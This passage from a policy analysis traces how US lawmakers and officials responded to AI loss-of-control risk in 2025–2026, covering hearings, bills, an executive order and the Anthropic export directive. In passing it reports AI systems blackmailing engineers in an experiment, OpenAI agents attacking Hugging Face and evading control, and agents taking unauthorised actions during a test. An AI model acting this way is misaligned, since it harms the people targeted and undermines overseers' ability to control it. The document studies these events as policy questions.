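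Disputes outside AI could also close the channel when the two governments need it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Soviet leaders kept the hotline open through worse quarrels, but they had lived through the Cuban missile crisis, and Chinese and American officials have not yet had a comparable scare over AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still unsettled.

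## How Congress responded

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP questioned three witnesses about AI. It heard the case for competing with China while also talking to it about catastrophic risk, fifteen months before the two governments agreed on an incident channel. The hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records how fourteen members responded to the idea that a loss of control anywhere would endanger everyone.

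### Beall's two races

Mark Beall, by then at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was a contest with China for economic, military and political advantage, which he called "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". The second was the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced systems whichever country built them.

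For the first race, he recommended stopping China's military from getting American technology, cutting regulation, and using AI to make American forces "twice as lethal at half the cost". For the second, he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for loss-of-control risk and for their use as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China on reducing the danger, provided each side could verify what the other did.

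Beall (2025) went further in his written statement, comparing the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, writing that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and suggesting that a treaty might be necessary. He left these points out of his opening remarks, where he promised steps "to assure American victory".

The race against China and the race against time are harder to separate than Beall suggested, because the same companies run both with the same chips. When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about regulation, Beall answered that each country's speed relative to the other was what mattered. He said the United States could adopt federal safeguards, keep accelerating, and slow China down to preserve the gap. That works in a race against China, but a country that accelerates has less time to learn how to control what it is building, no matter how far ahead of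 its rival it is.

Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, was more worried about hesitation. He said the United States could fail if "we take counsel of our fears" and slow down enough for China to overtake it, or if it carelessly let China take its inventions. When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down, Mahnken replied, "Absolutely". He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. However, a Chinese standards committee had warned nine months earlier that AI might try to seize control from humans.

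Mahnken opposed leaving AI to the market, which he called a potential misstep. He also feared that Chinese commanders might trust AI's advice too much and start a war they could not win. Jack Clark of Anthropic, the third witness, disputed the idea that safety and speed were in conflict. He said seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars, and that his company had so far seen no trade-off. His claim was about products in 2025 and does not cover a case where a developer has to hold back a model for months because it cannot control the model.

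### What the members took from it

John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, focused mainly on geopolitical competition. He opened by describing "a new Cold War" and promoted his Chip Security Act. His questions covered smuggling, chip exports, the lessons of Cold War controls and how to admit foreign talent safely, but not loss of control.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the senior Democrat, played a film clip of people fighting what he called a rogue AI army that had escaped human control. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe", and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. In the same statement he warned that China was trying to dominate AGI, which would "surveil and suppress us at every turn". This second danger is nearly the opposite of loss of control, because Beijing would have to control an AI system to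 use it to suppress Americans.

Other members did the same during questioning. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, raised the experiment in which Claude threatened to reveal an engineer's affair, and asked whether he should worry. Clark told him not to, because American companies did such research and published it. He said the severe risks could come from Chinese models, and that Americans would not learn of the same behaviour in them. Dunn then asked about hidden "sleeper" behaviour in Chinese AI. Clark estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test a single model for it, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

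Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked how the United States could benefit from AI that does its own research while keeping China from the same ability. Clark answered that nobody would want an AI system's successor to be designed by a system that occasionally attempts blackmail. Moran also asked which red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall answered that, for any country, the danger starts once a system can build its own successors. Moran agreed that this was a critical line and concluded that "we have to win this race".

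Only Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, put the whole shared-vulnerability argument to the witnesses. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, whether this could harm the world even if Americans got their "own houses into order", and whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor. She had used her time on energy, budget cuts and corporate responsibility, so she asked for written answers. Clark (2025) responded to two other members, Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens, in *Questions for the Record*, but did not address Tokuda's questions.

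Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries did with AI "at the extremes". Mahnken told him that the world was very far from one. When Moulton then asked how the United States could establish international norms, Clark's answer was largely about competition. He recommended stronger export controls, faster adoption of AI by American security agencies, and permanent legal authority for CAISI. He did not recommend talking to China, though he argued that the controls would preserve American bargaining power.

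Four of the fourteen members who spoke discussed AI systems acting against their makers or beyond human control: Democrats Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda, and Republicans Dunn and Moran. Members of both parties also showed interest in pure competition. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for the world, and he wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, also invoked the Manhattan Project.

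Observers who had wanted Congress to take the subject seriously were encouraged. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes Peter Wildeford, the critic of mutual sabotage, calling the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Mowshowitz was less impressed, and thought that most of the hearing was rhetoric about beating authoritarians and that Clark kept retreating from the most alarming things he could have said.

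### A bill for classified testing

When Krishnamoorthi announced his AGI Safety Act, he had not introduced it or published its text. He said it would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to people. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody knew how to ensure either. Such a law would therefore ban AGI until researchers solved the problem if officials enforced it strictly, but would change little if they accepted a company's assurances.

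Three months later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill much closer to Beall's request. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would work as follows:

1. The Energy Department would set up a programme of classified testing within 90 days.
2. Anyone developing a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations in training would have to take part, and hand over its code, training data and parameters on request.
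3. Testers would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss of control, deception of its operators and use as a weapon by an adversary.
4. The department would recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. It would also prepare options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, in case it seemed likely to arise.

A developer that refused to participate could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. But the bill sets no minimum test result, so a company that cooperated fully could still release a system that did badly in the tests. This falls well short of Krishnamoorthi's demand that AI be safe before release.

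Because the bill defines loss of control so broadly, a high score might reflect ignored formatting instructions as easily as attempts to avoid shutdown. For the results to be useful, the testers would have to grade the incidents by severity, perhaps with a scale like the one Stix and colleagues proposed.

The Senate referred the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. As of mid-2026, wtfvote.us' page on the bill listed no further action.

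### The hearings of 2026

By the following spring, the Select Committee had turned its attention to the theft of American AI. On April 16, 2026, it held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, wrote, "We are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher" (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026). He expected whoever had the best models and infrastructure to win. Mahmood told the hearing how Chinese developers were copying American models. By then, Ro Khanna had replaced Krishnamoorthi as the committee's senior Democrat. In 2025, Khanna had asked whether outside checks on high-risk AI should be compulsory.

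On June 11, Feith made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee. He said Anthropic's Mythos model had shown both the risks and the opportunities of frontier AI in areas such as hacking. He cited the model and recent news of chip smuggling to argue for a package of bills that would strengthen export controls to keep chips from China.

The witnesses at both hearings did not need loss of control to make their case. Theft and hacking have identifiable culprits, and the committees already had bills that dealt with them. In these two hearings, the warning that Beall and Tokuda had given a year earlier largely became a concern about China. Lawmakers who were writing rules for American companies did bring loss of control back to Congress that summer.

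### Bills after the Hugging Face attack

The main frontier AI bill of 2026 began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a larger draft released on June 4 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have overridden some state laws. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its treatment of state laws, according to Roll Call (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought that overriding so many state laws would make it do more harm than good.

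Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classes loss of control as a "critical safety incident", alongside the theft of a model's parameters and some kinds of deception by a model. It also lists a model "evading control" of its developer or user as one way a "catastrophic risk" can arise. The bill defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

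Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. The plan would have to cover whether to use a model inside the company as well as whether to release it, which matters because OpenAI's most troublesome agents ran on a model that the public never had. For the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether the precautions were adequate.

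The bill sets no minimum damage for a loss-of-control incident, so a company could not avoid reporting one just because nobody was hurt. But its list of definitions does not include "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify because it could still shut its agents down. The Hawley and Blumenthal definition would clearly have covered the attack, along with a lot of trivial misbehaviour. A workable definition would have to fall between that narrow reading and the Hawley and Blumenthal definition.

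The incident gave the FRONTIER Act's sponsors an example to cite. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that such an escape "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee according to *US HB9925* on LegiScan, a legislative tracker.

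Several narrower bills followed the same pattern. Moran, who had asked Beall for a red line, joined the California Democrat Ted Lieu in proposing the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Beall supported the bill, saying in a statement released by Lieu's office that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". An order under the act would do little about copies of a model running on computers the developer does not control.

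George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, took up the line that Beall had drawn in 2025 by proposing the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The act would track how good frontier systems are becoming at AI research, according to Whitesides's office (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Common Dreams reported that another bipartisan pair, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

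Concern about loss of control had therefore spread well beyond one committee, and it had not split along party lines. Lawmakers disagreed more sharply over how far a federal law should override state laws. But they had mostly dropped the foreign half of the argument, the risk that a Chinese laboratory might lose control of its AI. The six FRONTIER Act sponsors spoke of American leadership and staying ahead of adversaries, but none of them mentioned this risk. One likely reason is that Congress cannot impose audits on Chinese companies. Lawmakers also showed less interest in Beall's dialogue with Beijing than in his testing programme, although the ban on superintelligence proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would direct officials to seek international agreements.

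### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays its main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls". Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

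The figures match the FRONTIER Act's, so the main difficulty for loss of control is the word "imminent". An evaluator can show that a model gives useful instructions for making a virus by asking it for them, but showing that a model is about to escape is much harder, because it may behave well until it has an opportunity. The incidents of 2026 did damage far below these thresholds, so officials citing them would have had to argue that the next one might be enormously worse.

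Safety advocates criticized the draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it harder to stop a dangerous model legally than it is under existing law. The draft was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's framework from earlier that year, in which Amodei had written that transparency alone was no longer enough.

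Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put that framework into legislative language for a few offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He said Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new for the company to know how to turn them into law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered that a company's opening proposal tends to become the starting point for compromise. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the text. No member of Congress had introduced the draft.

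None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The three chip measures then closest to passing were part of the annual defence bill, and they would not require any laboratory in either country to show that it can control its AI.

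## How the White House and federal agencies responded

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so the Biden and Trump administrations relied on voluntary testing agreements, executive orders and export controls, which they could use under existing powers. Both used them mainly against people who might steal or misuse AI, and did much less about AI that its makers could not control.

### Biden's memorandum and Sullivan's warning

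The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) attributed the risks of AI to "deliberate misuse and accidents".

The memorandum came closest to addressing loss of control in its instructions for testing. It directed the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, to test models for "system autonomy" as well as for help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons. Within 180 days, the institute was to examine at least two unreleased models, partly to see whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models that could. A runaway system would need such abilities, but testing for them does not reveal whether a model would use them against its operators' wishes. Developers could also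 decline to take part.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, sounded more alarmed in his last days in office. When a reporter at a White House briefing on January 13, 2025, asked him to name the greatest threat to the country, he chose the speed at which AI would transform the world, ahead of China and Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). He then told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe.

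The harms Sullivan listed in that interview were the spread of lethal weapons, lost jobs and misinformation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) also says he feared "inadvertently unleashing" something with unforeseen capabilities, but this is a summary of his views, not a quotation. He said he was not an "AI doomer", though he urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI, as governments had done for nuclear weapons. But Axios reported that in private Biden's senior officials always came back to keeping China from winning. The administration's policies fit that account, since its chip controls were compulsory and its safety tests were voluntary.

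### Vance on pausing, and the AI Action Plan

Vice President J. D. Vance set the new administration's tone at a summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that the future of AI would be won "by building", not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). But he said this did not mean that all safety concerns would "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

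Three months later the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by a former OpenAI researcher and others in which a race with China can end with people losing control of AI. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #117* that he was pleasantly surprised by how seriously Vance was thinking about the subject.

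Vance's answer was more open than his Paris speech. He did not dismiss the possibility that AI could get out of control, but he weighed it against the risk of a Chinese system that stayed under Beijing's control. Katzke and Futerman would say that an agreement with inspections has to overcome his doubt about China.

The White House published its AI Action Plan that July. The plan's goal was American technological dominance, but it acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It therefore recommended a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), controlling AI systems and making them harder to attack. The stated reason was that armed forces cannot depend on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. This is a concern about misalignment, but the plan presented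 it as an obstacle to using AI in defence rather than as a danger that a system might escape.

The plan also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for hacking and weapons risks, and to check Chinese models for hidden back doors and for how closely they followed Communist Party talking points. Those instructions treat a Chinese model as a possible tool of a hostile state. Testing for propaganda would not prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory, the event at the centre of the shared-vulnerability argument.

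### The executive order of June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model made the danger of hacking seem more urgent to the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already worried about how banks would move money during a disastrous outage, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, and Mythos added to his worries in the spring of 2026. E&E News reported that he thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. By May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to fix weaknesses in their software.

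President Trump signed an executive order on June 2. As set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process for new models would work as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities and decides which ones are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
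3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences first.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

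The order's stated aims are to harden American networks against "external threats" and to stop adversaries from stealing American technology. It does not mention loss of control. It directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but it is less clear what that would mean for a company whose agents break in without being told to.

Testing a model's hacking ability still helps guard against loss of control, but under the order, government access begins only shortly before release. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a company fully complying with the order could have run that model internally for months without showing it to the government.

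### Why Anthropic had to withdraw two models

On June 12, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version with added safeguards that it had released to the public three days earlier. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

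In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). An administration official told Curi and Caputo that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get around its safeguards, and that Anthropic had turned down a request to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

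Anthropic disputed much of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the jailbreak it had seen demonstrated had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Fortune (2026), which traced the warning to Amazon, an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account of a refused request.

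In every version, the danger is that someone would use the model to do harm. Nobody in the government is reported to have argued that Anthropic could not control the model.

The law that Lutnick used may have shaped the reason he gave. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of his two legal grounds lets the department demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, so officials had to cite that risk to use the power. The rule names particular countries, but Lutnick's letter applied to all foreigners. The other ground was a 2018 power over emerging technologies that the department had never used before. The department had also long held that using software over the internet was not an export.

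A customer with employees in Canada sued. In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the department for the factual basis for the restrictions. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts called for the restrictions to end. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

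On June 26 Lutnick let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on July 1 both models became available again. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. The administration was influencing who could use the best models of two companies, less than a month after Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare later described this as a de facto licensing system.

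The government had taken a leading model off the market within hours, but for a reason unrelated to loss of control. Less than four weeks after Mythos 5 returned to the market, agents running on it took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the British AI Security Institute's test. Better protection against jailbreaks would not have prevented this, because no outsider had tampered with the model.

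### "They can slow down any time they want to"

By September, AI executives were asking governments to restrain them. They increasingly believed they could not safely slow the AI race on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%, which he called low. Amodei's call to slow down came a few days later.

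President Trump rejected the idea. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. He said slowing down would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). On the day he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

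Bessent answered the executives differently, telling a House committee on September 15 that AI companies could "stop any time they want to". Six days later he said on CNBC, "They can slow down any time they want to." *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him refusing to give the companies a "liability shield". He held OpenAI's management, not the AI, responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

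He was right about any one company, since OpenAI or Anthropic could have halted a training run that afternoon, but the executives could not easily stop together. The antitrust exemptions Amodei wanted would let companies coordinate, whereas a liability shield would excuse them from paying for the damage they caused.

Holding companies liable gives them a reason to prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Liability is a much weaker deterrent to a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue, and American courts have little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou.

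Bessent's advice is also hard to reconcile with the president's position, because a company that followed it would be doing what Trump said would help China. And in June, when officials feared what foreign spies might do with Mythos, they did not leave the decision to Anthropic.

Other officials showed some unease but proposed no limits. Vance spoke of a "spiritual dark energy" around AI, though he meant people treating chatbots as persons and certain other uses, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that in early October Bessent criticised "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable.

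Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set the bounds of that cooperation. In New Delhi in February he had complained of an "atmosphere of fear" in international forums such as the United Nations dialogue on AI, and said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". After the September summit he wrote that the new dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. That rule allows an incident channel between two governments but not an international inspectorate for training runs, which a verified limit would probably need.

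### What the agencies test for

The published instructions to federal agencies mostly concern what a person could do with a model.

| Agency | What it has instructions to test | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, autonomy; back doors and political bias in Chinese models | Misuse, with some attention to loss of control |
| NSA | Hacking ability, in classified tests | Misuse |
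| Energy Department | Knowledge useful for nuclear and radiological weapons | Misuse |

Only CAISI's row mentions autonomy, and that instruction dates from the Biden memorandum. When CAISI and Britain tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026, they measured its hacking ability. The NSA's tests are secret and may cover more than hacking, but Trump's order specifies only "advanced cyber capabilities".

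A test for loss of control would have to measure behaviour. Testers could give a model a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, make the setting appear real, and count how often it breaks the rule. Anthropic did something similar when it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record of its attack. The same method would work on Chinese open-weight models, which American testers can download without permission. Officials now have very little direct evidence on whether Chinese systems are harder to control than American ones, and these tests would provide some.

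Money is a constraint too. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in 2024, less than half of what Astral Codex Ten guessed a single company might spend on testing under the safety bills it examined. The Pentagon has far larger budgets, and the 2026 defence act requires it to develop standard ways of assessing models, but its AI strategy describes moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

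Responsibility is also split among agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the American nor the Chinese government has a body that combines technical testing, security authority and access to top leaders. In Washington, the Treasury has led the talks with China, the Commerce Department employs CAISI's testers, and the NSA runs the classified tests. If Beijing reported a runaway agent, the officials who had negotiated the channel would need others to interpret the report.

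### What officials accepted, and why

Officials accepted that advanced AI is a matter of national security and that American networks are not ready for it. Bessent went further and included uncontrolled agents in the dangers to discuss with China. The administration would not accept that American companies should slow down, that safety tests should be mandatory, or that any international body should set limits.

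The administration raised the problem of uncontrolled agents with Beijing but left company managers to control American ones. Congress did nearly the reverse, writing rules for American companies and mostly overlooking accidents in China. The shared-vulnerability argument supports neither choice, and the administration's is harder to defend given that nearly all the known break-ins in 2026 involved American models.

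What Mythos could do in the hands of a hacker explains how far the administration moved in June better than the other possible explanations, which are lobbying by safety advocates, the incidents, and the politics of the summits with Xi. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate inside the administration about that risk. The incidents cannot have prompted the order signed on June 2 or the letter sent on June 12, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the public heard of the other break-ins later.

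The incidents probably helped bring loss of control into the talks with China. When Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, both sides were mainly worried about hacking. By October, Bessent had been answering questions about Hugging Face and was listing uncontrolled agents among the subjects. Summit politics better explains the timing and the modest terms. Bessent proposed a notification system four days before Xi arrived at the White House, and the two governments could announce a channel without settling anything about chips. Bessent had said in May that he did not think there would be AI talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On that view, the American lead made the talks possible, which gave the administration another reason to protect it.

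Advocates seem to have had the least effect on policy, even though their ideas had reached senior officials. Vance read *AI 2027* and came away unsure whether the United States could risk pausing. The laboratory employees who petitioned Washington in July did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford, by then at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that many of them did not want a pause. The published terms of the dialogue and the incident channel omit the international work on pacing tools that the employees had requested. This assessment rests on dates and on what officials chose to tell reporters, so private persuasion may have mattered more than the public record suggests.
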